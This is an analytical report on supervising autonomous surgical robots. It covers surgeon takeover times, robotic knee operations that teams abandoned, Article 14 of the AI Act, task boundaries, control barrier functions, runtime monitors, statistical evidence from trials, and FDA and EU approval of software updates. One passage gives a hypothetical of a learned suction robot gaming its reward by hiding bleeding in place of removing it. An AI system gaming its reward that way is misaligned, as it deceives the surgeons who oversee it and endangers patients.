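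The supervisor's position also matters. Surgeons stand beside a bone-milling robot, but they may supervise future soft-tissue robots from a console. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* says the console is typically 2 to 5 metres from the patient and warns that its restricted view may make the surgeon slower to notice that the patient is deteriorating. Alert colleagues at the table can compensate, but *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that they can become disengaged when the surgeon controls more of the instruments and leaves them less to do. Surgeons could become disengaged in the same way if a robot took over more of their work.

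### A driving test at a surgical console

Researchers working on self-driving cars have studied more directly how people take over from a machine. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) turned a da Vinci console into a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers let a simulated car drive itself for 40 to 60 seconds while they typed a message on a phone, with their heads outside the console. An alarm then sounded 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and the driver had to take control. In two of the four scenarios, the alarm was false and the pedestrian was on the pavement.

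Drivers first moved the controls after an average of 2.70 seconds in runs without a collision and 2.82 seconds in runs with one. Takeover time did not predict who would crash. Drivers seemed more aware of their surroundings in runs without a collision (scoring 3.87) than in runs with one (2.79), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The link between awareness and collisions was statistically significant only in the last two scenarios. With practice, drivers became slightly more aware of their surroundings but no faster at taking over, and driving experience made no detectable difference.

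These results suggest that a fast reaction is of limited use to someone who does not yet understand the problem. The times don't transfer directly to surgery. The drivers had been looking at a phone, whereas a surgeon is supposed to be watching the robot. The drivers also had to steer, and the researchers had warned them of a penalty for unnecessary braking, while a surgeon may only need to press a button. On the other hand, the drivers had an alarm, and many surgical errors would not trigger one. They also waited at most a minute, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone would watch a robot through a long operation. Levendovics and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods and tend to trust the automation too much.

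The table shows roughly how far a tool would travel during three of these response times, not counting the time the machine needs to stop.

| Average response | Time | Travel at 1 mm per second | Travel at 5 mm per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal at a tone, with no other task | 0.63 s | 0.6 mm | 3.1 mm |
| Pressing a pedal at a tone while drilling with navigation | 1.15 s | 1.2 mm | 5.8 mm |
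| Taking over a car after an alarm | 2.7 s | 2.7 mm | 13.5 mm |

With a 2 mm margin, none of these responses would be fast enough at 5 mm per second, and only the two pedal responses would be fast enough at 1 mm per second. A safe design would need a wider margin, because these times are averages and many individual responses are slower.

### Operations that surgeons finished by hand

Bone-milling robots have been in use long enough to show how often teams abandon them during operations. In *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, Nogalo, Meena and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 studies of robotic knee replacement and found reports of abandoned operations only for robots that cut by themselves. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* covers the first 100 Robodoc knee replacements, from Frankfurt, and *Evidence for robots* describes a randomised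 trial of Robodoc hip replacement. Stulberg and Zadzilka (2021) break down the American trial of TSolution One in *Active robotic technologies for total knee arthroplasty*.

| Series | Robotic operations | Robot abandoned | Cause or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Robodoc knees, Frankfurt | 100 | 5 (5%) | Technical problems |
| Knees with CASPAR, another bone-milling robot | 70 | 1 (1%) | Defective registration marker |
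| Robodoc knees, published in 2011 | 100 | 22 (22%) | 2 during planning, 5 after anaesthesia, 5 after the surgeon opened the knee, 10 after milling began |
| Robodoc knees, Singapore | 31 | 3 (10%) | One motor error, two workspace errors |
| TSolution One knees, United States | 115 | 8 (7%) | One accidental shut-off, two failed workspace checks, 5 after the robot had milled the thigh bone |
| Robodoc hips, randomised trial | 74 | 18% | System failure |

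Nogalo and colleagues list 62 operations for the 2011 series, but their percentages imply 100. The higher number fits the 22% that Liow and colleagues cite. Assuming 100 operations in that series, teams abandoned the robot in 39 of the 416 knee operations overall, or about 9%. This is only a rough average because the machines and methods changed over the years.

Few of these cases show a surgeon catching an error in time. Most of the known causes are technical failures or checks that the robot did not pass. According to Stulberg and Zadzilka, TSolution One stops milling if its probes detect that the bone has moved, and will not start if it cannot reach the whole cutting area. These functions work whether or not the surgeon is paying attention. The table would not include cases in which a surgeon paused the cutter, moved a tendon aside and carried on.

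The best example of stopping for a visible danger comes from patients with joints damaged by haemophilia. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* records ten robotic knee operations that surgeons finished conventionally. In six, the bones were too deformed for the team to register. In the other four, the reason was "interruption of the patellar tendon" during milling, which probably means the tendon was in the cutter's way. It is unclear whether the surgeons stopped before the cutter touched it.

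Supervision may sometimes have come too late to prevent injury. Nogalo and colleagues list one trial in which, of 32 patients who had robotic surgery, one had a ruptured patellar tendon and one had an injured peroneal nerve. In another trial, two of 50 had abrasions of the tendon. Their review does not establish whether the cutter caused each injury or whether anyone tried to stop it. Without that information, nobody can work out how often a supervising surgeon stops the robot in time.

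The American results are more encouraging about what happens after a stop. None of the surgeons had used this robot for knee replacement on patients before, yet they finished all eight operations by hand, and the trial recorded no damage to ligaments, nerves or blood vessels. But it excluded patients with severe deformities or earlier open surgery on the knee, whose operations would probably be harder to finish by hand. THINK Surgical paid for the trial, and Stulberg is a paid consultant who holds stock or options in the company.

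Surgeon-guided robots can fail too. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* found that 71 of 521 reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2021 (about 14%) mentioned a switch to manual surgery. This doesn't show the share of operations in which a switch happened, and the count doesn't separate autonomous robots from guided ones.

### What Article 14 requires of the design

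Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This requirement will apply to medical devices from August 2028. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build them into the machine, where technically feasible, or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The design must enable the supervisor to perform several tasks, as appropriate and proportionate, only some of which require attention during the operation.

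| What the supervisor must be able to do | Does it depend on attention during the operation? |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | Mostly no; training and instructions come first |
| Monitor the system and detect anomalies | Yes |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Yes |
| Interpret its output correctly | No for a plan made beforehand, yes for a display during cutting |
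| Decide not to use it, or override its output | No before the start, yes once the robot is moving |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state | Pressing the button does; halting safely does not |

Stopping the robot safely can require more than cutting its power. If the robot is holding a blood vessel, cutting the power might let the vessel bleed. The manufacturer therefore has to work out what a safe halt means at each stage of the task, and how well it does this doesn't depend on how alert the surgeon is.

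Article 14 sets no maximum reaction time and doesn't require a test with real supervisors. A manufacturer might try to comply by providing a good manual, a clear display and a stop button, without showing that surgeons can use the button in time. The word "effectively" gives an assessor some grounds to ask for that evidence. Even surgeons who have been warned about automation bias can still stop watching closely after 200 uneventful operations.

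Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of Article 14 as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. This makes sense when a surgeon can recognise a tendon that the robot's sensors cannot, but much less sense for a fast software fault. A surgeon with a fraction of a second to react probably can't stop a fault that engineers couldn't guard against with months to study the system.

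Gaube and colleagues do not expect one person to handle all oversight, which they divide into stopping a single error in real time, tracking a system's performance over many cases, and enforcing the rules. The surgeon only has to do the first.

### Approvals, pauses and alarms

People who trust supervision can reply that it doesn't depend mainly on the surgeon's reaction in the last half-second. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that more autonomy does not mean less human oversight, because staff still set the robot up and choose its task and path. They make most of these decisions without time pressure. On this view, the surgeon should control the robot mainly before it moves and at planned pauses, and an alarm should alert the surgeon when attention is needed in between.

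In the American trial of TSolution One, the manufacturer drafted each plan from the surgeon's usual preferences, and the surgeon formally accepted it before the operation. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for STAR, a research robot that sews intestine, in which the surgeon can select a suture plan, change it and start it. With AquaBeam, the prostate water jet, the surgeon sets the depth and contours beforehand, and the system cannot operate outside them.

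A surgeon who approves the robot's plan beforehand can catch errors in the plan, but not the robot's departures from it. Automation bias may also weaken this check, because a surgeon who has signed 50 sound drafts may look less carefully at the next. A simple experiment would be to plant errors in some draft plans and count how many errors surgeons find, but nobody seems to have published one for bone-milling robots.

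Pauses are more reliable when the machine enforces them. With TSolution One, the surgeon touches about 70 points on the thigh and shin bones, and the robot rejects the registration if the points don't fit. It also checks its working range before milling each bone. Two of the American patients had manual surgery because the robot failed this check before it had cut anything. The small robot proposed for the uterus would similarly wait for approval before cutting. But if a suturing robot had to wait for approval of every stitch, surgeons might soon approve them out of habit.

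The supervising surgeon usually has to decide when to step in, which is a heavy burden because it requires watching continuously and predicting what the robot will do next. Alarms are meant to remove the need for constant watching. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a robot that requests help when it is uncertain, and tests the idea on a da Vinci research system that handles soft, deformable material, with people able to intervene. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) instead uses software to monitor the robot's movements. It found that errors depend on the gesture under way, such as a particular part of a suture, and that a monitor can detect them more accurately if it takes the gesture into account.

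An experiment outside surgery gives some support to robots that ask for help. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a robot collecting objects while they also did a tracking task. Their trust in the robot averaged 7.37 after it succeeded, only slightly lower at 7.03 after it asked for help, and 6.6 after it failed. Stepping in did take up their attention, as their performance on the tracking task averaged 82% at normal speed but fell below 75% whenever they interrupted the robot.

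False alarms are a serious problem. In the Leipzig experiment, the brake often stopped the drill for technical reasons, such as the camera losing sight of the drill. Participants took 100 minutes with the system and 64 without it, and rated their frustration at 15.0 out of 20 with it, compared with 6.4 without. A surgeon who gets many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. An alarm also can't warn of a danger the robot can't detect, such as a tendon in TSolution One's path.

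Supervisors can also step in too readily. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot exploring an area with walls and narrow passages. Novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Experienced users gave it more time and stepped in only when they saw it failing or working inefficiently. But one experienced user who had intervened thought the robot might have corrected itself with more time. In surgery, after a needless stop, a surgeon might have to finish by hand an operation that the robot would have completed safely.

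Surgeons therefore need practice in judging when to stop and what to do next. Khanna and colleagues call for training in recognising errors and taking over, along with protocols for switching to manual surgery. A randomised trial supports part of this approach. Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025) gave a *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* to some of 31 residents and senior surgeons dealing with simulated faults on a da Vinci. The checklist cut the time they needed to resolve the third fault by 43%. The faults were already apparent, so it helped surgeons recover from them but not notice them.

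*The robotic PIANO* proposes measuring how long people take to detect a fault, recover from it and take over control. For a bone-milling robot, a manufacturer could introduce unannounced faults, some late in a long session, while surgeons supervise the robot cutting plastic knees. The slowest responses would help set the robot's maximum speed near a nerve or tendon. If no practical speed gave those surgeons enough time to intervene, the robot would need a safeguard that works without them.

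## Who should verify what the robot may do

A safeguard that works without the surgeon needs exact limits, so somebody has to write down what the robot may do before anyone can check it. In the United States, FDA clearance does part of this by listing procedures. Medtronic's November clearance for Hugo covers every general operation in the upper abdomen, but only groin hernia repair and appendix removal in the lower abdomen. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) write that the agency once cleared surgical robots as general tools and now clears new ones for specific uses. They object that this treats a robot almost like a therapy that must be judged by patients' long-term results.

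The objection is reasonable for a robot that a surgeon steers, because the surgeon adapts the same instruments to each operation. But a list of procedures is not detailed enough for a robot that acts by itself, because an entry such as "knee replacement" does not specify how fast the cutter may move near a tendon or what should happen if the leg shifts.

### A task boundary for TSolution One

A fuller task boundary for TSolution One might look like the draft below. Most of the conditions follow from published accounts of the robot. The figures for speed, fit and bone movement are invented, and the manufacturer would have to replace them with measured ones.

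| Part of the boundary | Draft limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | First total knee replacement; the robot mills the thigh bone and shin bone to a plan the surgeon has accepted | The surgeon still balances the soft tissues and cements the implant |
| Anatomy | Only bone inside the planned cutting volume, with tendons and ligaments held out of the way | The robot cannot tell bone from soft tissue |
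| Patients excluded | Severe deformity, earlier open surgery on the knee, metal near the planned cuts | The American trial left out the first two groups, and metal can distort a CT scan |
| Speed | At most 5 mm per second, and 1 mm per second within 5 mm of a tendon or nerve | The surgeon has at least 5 seconds to stop a cutter that is 5 mm away |
| Force | Halt if the force on the cutter leaves the range measured in tests on bone | A sudden rise may mean metal or a jam, and a sudden drop may mean soft tissue |
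| Sensor quality | Registration points fit the bone model to within 1 mm on average; halt if a bone moves by 1 mm | The cuts are only as accurate as the match between the model and the leg |
| Conditions at the start | Working-range check passed for each bone, stop button tested, manual instruments in the room | Workspace errors ended two of the Singapore operations |
| Handover | On a halt, the cutter stops turning and the arm holds still until the surgeon orders it back; a named surgeon finishes by hand | An arm that withdrew by itself could injure tissue on the way out |

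The trial gives no evidence about the excluded patients, so their exclusion does not show that the robot is unsafe for them. Writing down the exclusions can still spare patients a wasted attempt. In the haemophilia series, deformed bones prevented registration in six patients, who could have had conventional surgery from the start if there had been a clear exclusion.

The handover plan is the hardest part to write because its demands change during the operation. If TSolution One stops before cutting, the surgeon can do an ordinary knee replacement, but if it stops halfway through milling the thigh bone, the usual cutting guides may not sit properly on the partly milled surface. *The robotic PIANO* suggests deciding, for each phase of the operation, who may permit an action, start it, veto it, take over and rescue the patient. An arrangement that works during a calm dissection may fail when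 the patient bleeds. This suggestion is sensible, but the framework behind it is untested.

The manufacturer should set the initial limits on what the robot may do, because only it has measured the forces and stopping distances. A hospital could then narrow these limits to suit its staff and equipment, and a surgeon could narrow them again for a particular patient. Neither should widen them without new evidence.

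In the United States, a surgeon may legally use a device outside its labelled purpose, so a limit stated only on the label can be ignored. The manufacturer could have the software block any operation outside the limits, but that would also stop a careful surgeon with a good reason to proceed. A workable compromise would be to have the software enforce the physical limits, such as maximum speed and no cutting after a failed registration, and let the surgeon override a patient exclusion after recording why. The exclusions come from the trial and are cautious guesses about which patients might do badly. A failed registration means that the robot's model does not match the patient's leg, so cutting would be unsafe whatever the surgeon's clinical judgment.

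### What the manufacturer, the hospital and the surgeon can catch

A written boundary gives the manufacturer a list of tests. For each limit, its engineers can try one case just inside and one just outside. With the draft above, they would check that the robot accepts a registration with an average error of 0.9 mm and rejects one at 1.1 mm. They can also run tests that would be unsafe near a patient, such as cutting the power in mid-stroke, loosening the leg or feeding the software a scan of the wrong knee. These tests are good at finding design faults and wrong settings that affect every copy of the robot.

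They are weaker at showing how the robot behaves outside the laboratory, especially if much of the testing is in simulation. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found only seven studies that tested the same learned skill both in simulation and on a real robot. The tasks included pulling tissue aside, cutting, and steering a guidewire. Success rates ranged from 10 percentage points higher on the real robot to 50 points higher in simulation. Average position errors differed by at most 0.61 mm, so a robot can move almost exactly as it did in simulation and still fail far more often, for example if its gripper reaches the right place but loses its hold on wet tissue.

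The hospital's acceptance test should be narrower and check whether this particular robot performs as the manufacturer promised in this room and with this team. Staff might mill a few plastic knees and measure the cuts, much as physicists irradiate a dummy to test a CyberKnife. If damage in transit has shifted every cut by 2 mm, staff will see the error when they measure the first knee. The test can also reveal that the hospital's CT scanner uses unsuitable settings or that the setup team has misunderstood how to pin the leg.

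A hospital's own tests are unlikely to reveal a rare fault. If the software fails once in 500 operations, a hospital that tests it on ten plastic knees has a 2% chance of seeing the failure, while a manufacturer that runs 3,000 suitable tests has a 99.8% chance. It makes little sense to ask every hospital to look for such faults, and it would be wrong to reassure patients that a hospital had looked and found none.

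Just before the operation, the surgeon can confirm that the plan belongs to this patient, the implant size is sensible, the leg is firmly fixed and no soft tissue lies in the cutter's path. The surgeon can also touch a recognisable point on the bone with a probe and compare its position with the one on the screen, which can expose a poor registration that the software has accepted. No manufacturer or hospital committee can make these checks in advance. But the surgeon has only a few minutes and sees only the screen and the open knee, so these checks cannot find a software fault that has yet to appear.

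Three checks help most when they look for different things, which is a reason to give each party its own list instead of a copy of the same one. If each check missed one dangerous fault in ten, independently of the others, only one in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, the misses are not independent. The Therac-25 fault got past both the manufacturer's tests and the hospital physicist's calibration check because neither included an experienced operator typing quickly.

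### How software keeps the tool inside the boundary

A written limit on where the cutter may go protects a patient only if something enforces it. The simplest method is a *virtual fixture*, a region defined in software that the tool may not leave or may not enter. If a surgeon is guiding the tool by hand, the robot resists when the tool reaches the edge, and if the robot is moving by itself, the controller rejects any movement that would cross the edge. The brake on the Leipzig drill worked on a similar principle, though it could stop the drill but not redirect it.

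A wall of this kind has a practical weakness, because a fast-moving arm may not be able to stop when it gets there. A *control barrier function* deals with this by making the robot slow down as it approaches. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the forbidden region. The controller then accepts only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

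where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Suppose *h* is the distance between the cutter and a protected zone around a nerve, and α is 0.5 per second. When the cutter is 10 mm away, it may approach at up to 5 mm per second. At 2 mm the limit is 1 mm per second, and at 0.2 mm it is 0.1 mm per second. The permitted speed reaches zero at the edge, so the cutter can come very close but cannot cross. If the planned movement would break the limit, the controller substitutes the nearest movement that would not.

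In the earlier example of a tool moving at 5 mm per second, 2 mm from a nerve, the surgeon had 0.4 seconds to prevent an injury. A controller with this barrier would not have allowed that speed at that distance. The surgeon's reaction time would matter only if the barrier failed, for example because a motor stopped responding to the controller.

The method is especially useful for robots that learn from data. An assessor may not be able to tell why a learned program proposes a certain movement, but can still examine the much smaller program that decides whether to allow it. If the mathematical model of the arm is correct, engineers can prove that the tool will stay outside the forbidden region whatever the learned program proposes, which no number of successful trials could establish.

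However, the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The arm must be able to brake hard enough to obey the limit, so engineers have to build its momentum into *h*. The robot must also measure the distance correctly. If its position could be wrong by 1 mm, the engineers need to move the edge out by 1 mm, which may leave a strip of bone uncut beside a ligament. And if a tendon slips into the cutting area, the barrier won't protect it, because the barrier is still set around the tendon's old position.

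*Runtime monitors* cover some of these gaps. They are separate programs that check, while the robot works, whether the conditions for safe operation still hold, and halt the robot if they do not. TSolution One has such a check, which uses probes to detect when a bone has moved. The barrier relies on a map of the leg, which is wrong once the bone moves, so the monitor stops the robot. A monitor should have its own sensor where possible, since a barrier and a monitor that share one camera would both fail if blood covered the lens. A strict threshold will cause many false alarms, which frustrated the Leipzig participants.

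Neither technique makes a robot good at surgery, so someone still has to test the robot's decisions. A robot that never moved would satisfy the inequality. During gallbladder removal, a barrier could keep the scissors away from the liver, but if two nearby ducts both lay inside the permitted area, the barrier could not determine which one to cut.

Researchers who train surgical robots by trial and error have done little of this verification. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning* covers 220 studies. Fewer than 3% of those that used reinforcement learning reported explicit safety constraints (such as control barrier functions), formal verification, or an evaluation aligned with regulators' requirements. Most of the robots were tested only in simulation, to show that a skill was possible, so the figure does not prove that they were dangerous. But a company that wanted to sell one would have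 to build almost the whole safety case itself.

The gap matters more for a robot trained this way than for one that follows a fixed cutting file. The trained robot learns by maximising a numerical reward, and it may find a way to score well that no surgeon intended. For example, a suction tool rewarded for removing blood from the camera's view might learn to hide the bleeding by pressing against the tissue. The review also finds that most of these systems learn one skill for one setup and cope poorly with different instruments or anatomy. Limiting them to narrow tasks therefore reflects what they can do, as well as regulators' caution.

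### Eight gallbladders

STAR, the robot that sews intestine, and its successors have attracted more attention than any safety proof. On 9 July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, with colleagues at Stanford, published an experiment in *Science Robotics* on a system called SRT-H. According to HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*, the robot learned from videos of operations to recognise anatomy, handle tissue and use surgical instruments. It then carried out a 17-action phase of a gallbladder removal without human guidance, succeeding in all eight trials.

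SRT-H can also correct its own movements, which fixed-plan robots such as TSolution One generally cannot. An assessor should count these corrections separately from the final results, because a robot that needs three attempts to grasp a duct will score the same eight out of eight as one that needs only one. In a living patient, the two extra grasps could tear tissue.

The researchers tested the robot on animal tissue outside the body, which does not breathe or block the camera's view with blood when a vessel tears. According to HuffPost, the same team's earlier robot, STAR, operated on the intestine of a live pig in 2022, under controlled conditions. STAR needed more preparation and adapted less well when tissue changed. The newer robot is more adaptable, but its test was easier than the one STAR passed.

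### How much a perfect score proves

Eight successes in eight trials can't rule out a fairly unreliable robot, because such a robot could get the same score by luck. If a robot fails in one operation out of five, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

Statisticians usually ask which failure rates would make the observed result very unlikely, with a chance below 5%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

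p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight trials, *p* is about 0.31, so we can be 95% confident that SRT-H fails in less than about 31% of such trials. For larger numbers of trials, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of faultless trials.

| Faultless cases in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
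| 115 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for 115 cases represents the American trial of TSolution One. None of the adverse events that the company counted occurred in the trial, but they could still affect up to about one patient in 40. The last row gives the number of cases without a failure that a manufacturer would need to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. A single failure would raise that number to about 4,700.

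Counting each of SRT-H's 17 actions separately does not provide more evidence about the whole operation. The robot completed 136 actions across the eight trials, which lowers the upper limit on its failure rate to 2.2% per action. But a patient needs all 17 actions to go right, and a 2.2% chance of failure on each gives a 31% chance that at least one fails, the same limit as before.

The arithmetic also holds only if the test cases resemble the patients. Tests on 3,000 healthy gallbladders would provide little evidence about how a robot would handle an inflamed one, in which the ducts may be swollen and stuck together. A manufacturer testing a bone-milling robot on plastic knees around the clock, at an hour per knee, could complete 3,000 tests in 125 days. Those tests would provide excellent evidence about the motors and the cutting software but none about how the robot performs around tendons.

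Whoever can pool cases will reach these numbers soonest. A hospital that did 200 robotic knee replacements a year would need 15 years to collect 3,000. The manufacturer in the earlier example, with 200 surgeons using its robot, could collect that many within eight weeks, but the patients treated in those weeks would be the test subjects. Regulators are unlikely to require a trial of 3,000 patients before a moderate-risk device is sold, given that only 19 of the 49 robots in the LASR count had any clinical data in or alongside their public files.

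The best way to reduce the number of patients a clinical trial needs is to establish more before it starts. If engineers can prove mathematically that the cutter stays within the planned volume whenever the registration is accurate, the trial doesn't have to test whether the cutting software stays within its limits. It can measure how often the registration is wrong and how often soft tissue gets in the way. Those problems are probably more common than one in 1,000, and a trial of a few hundred patients has a good chance of finding them.

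### The FDA's draft guidance and workshop

The FDA has started with surgeon-controlled robots, which are more familiar than autonomous ones. That is understandable, since Intuitive reported more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a list of announcements from the agency's device centre, dates the draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices to 24 September 2026. Medmarc thinks it is the centre's first formal guidance on the subject, more than 30 years after surgeons first used such a robot in the United States.

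The draft sets out what manufacturers should submit before sale. Kelly reports that its 50 pages cover system stability, latency (the delay between a command and the movement), control of the instruments' motion and position, the camera image, software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. Much of this would also be useful for an autonomous robot. The accuracy of a cutter's position matters whether a surgeon or the robot controls it, and for TSolution One the important delay is between pressing the stop button and the cutter stopping.

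Medmarc says the draft applies to teleoperated systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. The draft excludes autonomous robots, robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, and certain robotic catheters, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to autonomous and remote systems.

That line is hard to apply to TSolution One. The draft probably does not cover the robot, although a surgeon supervises it throughout, which seems to put it within scope. Slides by FDA staff define autonomous medical devices as those that perform certain tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention", and that describes the robot while it mills. If the draft does exclude it, a robot that the FDA has cleared four times would have no guidance written for it.

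The comments on the FDA's draft guidance mostly concern the burden on manufacturers. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements, better agreement with the FDA's other guidance, and answers about animal tests and simulation. AdvaMed, the US device makers' association, asked the agency on 23 November to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. A risk-based approach could reduce the requirements for simple robots, but if taken seriously it would mean stricter ones for a robot that cuts without a surgeon controlling it.

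The question about simulation matters most for autonomy because developers of learned robots rely heavily on simulation. A gap of up to 50 percentage points between simulated and real success is too large for a regulator to accept simulated results on trust. The FDA could first ask for real tests that match the simulated ones, then give the simulation weight only where the results agree. The agency will have to decide soon, since the final version is among its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

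The workshop on autonomous robots followed on 2 and 3 December. The FDA aimed to better understand how people use these machines, according to its *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). The programme included terminology, technical considerations and future policy, according to Medmarc. No account of what the participants said seems to have appeared by 5 December. The inclusion of terminology suggests that the FDA is at an early stage in this work, because it cannot set tests for autonomous robots until it has decided which robots are autonomous.

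An earlier version of the SAGES white paper notes that regulators designed their device classes for products with fixed functions, not for machines that combine hardware with AI. The competency assessment that the FDA is considering for generative AI might suit such machines better, but it would almost certainly need new legislation, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*. Until Congress acts, manufacturers of autonomous robots will probably have to agree on tests with the FDA for each product.

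### What a notified body and the IEC standards add

In the European Union, the notified body audits the company's quality system and examines its technical file, which includes the risk analysis, the clinical evaluation and the results of software testing. For most devices below the highest risk class, it may examine a representative product from each group rather than every model. It audits the company again at least once a year and must visit unannounced at least once every five years.

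A notified body can ask for further tests if the file is unconvincing, but it does not normally set up the robot and try to make it fail. The MDR also does not require a task boundary in the form drafted above. The information that would go into one is spread across the statement of intended purpose, the contraindications, the instructions for use and the risk file, and a hospital usually sees only some of these.

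Manufacturers often use technical standards to organise their evidence. IEC 80601-2-77, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2019, sets requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. *Basic safety* concerns direct physical hazards such as electric shock. *Essential performance* means a clinical function whose loss, or decline beyond the manufacturer's specified limits, would create an unacceptable risk. For a bone-milling robot, staying inside the planned cutting volume is an obvious candidate. The standard gives an assessor good reason to ask for a numerical limit, but the manufacturer sets it.

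IEC TR 60601-4-1, from 2017, deals directly with autonomy, but as a technical report it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Manufacturers can use it to analyse risk and usability for equipment with a degree of autonomy by identifying who monitors the situation, who generates the options, who selects one and who carries it out. With TSolution One, the software and the surgeon prepare the plan together, the surgeon accepts it and the robot executes it. During cutting, the robot monitors bone movement and the surgeon monitors soft tissue. This description is more useful for testing than a single level of autonomy, because each function can fail in its own way. A manufacturer can test the robot's detection of bone movement on a bench, but it needs surgeons to test how well people notice a slipping tendon.

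### Dividing the work

The manufacturer should have to define the limits of the robot's task in writing, build the software that enforces them, and prove as much as it can before the robot treats its first patient. It is best placed to do this because it has the code and can pool cases across hospitals. The hospital should verify its own robot, room and team, and the surgeon should verify the patient and the setup. Neither should be asked to vouch for the software, because neither knows enough about it to do so.

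An independent laboratory should repeat the manufacturer's critical tests. For a robot like TSolution One, these might check how it responds to a shifted bone, a bad registration or a soft object in the cutter's path.

An FDA contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 is a small precedent. ECRI, a non-profit that tests medical devices, will track how AI-enabled devices perform in US hospitals. It will analyse 12 months of data, test some devices in its own laboratory and publish the results. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, warned that a device that does well in studies before sale can behave differently across hospitals and patients.

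The contract has two limits as a model for surgical robots. ECRI will test devices already on the market, so its findings will come after the first patients have been treated. It will also test only AI-enabled devices, which may exclude a robot that cuts bone by itself from a predetermined file, although a fault in that file could injure a patient just as badly.

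## Who should approve software updates

A test result applies to the software the robot was running during the test. When the manufacturer changes that software, some earlier results may no longer hold, and somebody has to decide how much testing to repeat before the robot uses the new version on a patient.

Take an invented update to TSolution One. The surgeon currently touches about 70 points on the thigh bone and shin bone, and the software works out where each bone lies. Suppose THINK Surgical writes a new matching algorithm that needs only 40 points and saves a few minutes of surgery. For each bone, the algorithm looks for the rotation and shift of the CT model that minimise

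E = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²

where each d is the distance from one touched point to the surface of the model, and n is the number of points.

A match can be wrong even when E is small. The shaft of the thigh bone is roughly a cylinder, so if most of the points lie near it, the model can rotate around the shaft's axis with little change in the distances. A 3-degree rotation error would misplace the edge of a cut 40 mm from the axis by about 2 mm (40 × tan 3°). With fewer points, such errors could become more common even if the average fit improves.

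Several parties would make decisions about this update.

| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change assessment | Manufacturer | Risk analysis; old and new algorithms tried on the same bones | The manufacturer's own quality staff |
| US authorisation | FDA, unless a change plan already covers the update | A new 510(k) submission | FDA |
| EU authorisation | Notified body, if the change is significant | Revised technical file | Notified body |
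| Local acceptance | Hospital | Release notes and a few test bones | Hospital, if the contract and the method of installation allow it |
| First use | Surgeon | Notice of the change, and training | Surgeon, by operating by hand |
| Rollback | Manufacturer; the hospital can stop using the robot at once | Failed registrations and injuries since the release | Regulator, if the old version is also unsafe |

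### The manufacturer's change assessment

The manufacturer first decides whether an update needs regulatory review, and often nobody outside the company sees that decision. Under US regulations, a company needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The test is broader for devices with premarket approval: any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs the FDA's agreement. If a change to a 510(k) device falls below the threshold, the company records its reasoning in its own files and releases the update.

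Under a separate FDA guidance on software changes, a company probably doesn't need a new 510(k) submission if the change only strengthens cybersecurity or returns the device to its cleared specification. It probably does need one if the change creates a new risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. The new matching algorithm would almost certainly need a submission, because a wrong match would shift every cut the robot makes.

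Repairs are harder to classify. If the matching software sometimes crashes, the company may regard a fix as a return to specification, but the fix could also change the result for a few unusual knees. The company has a financial reason to classify it as a return to specification. FDA inspectors can disagree when they later read the file, but by then surgeons may have used the new version on hundreds of patients.

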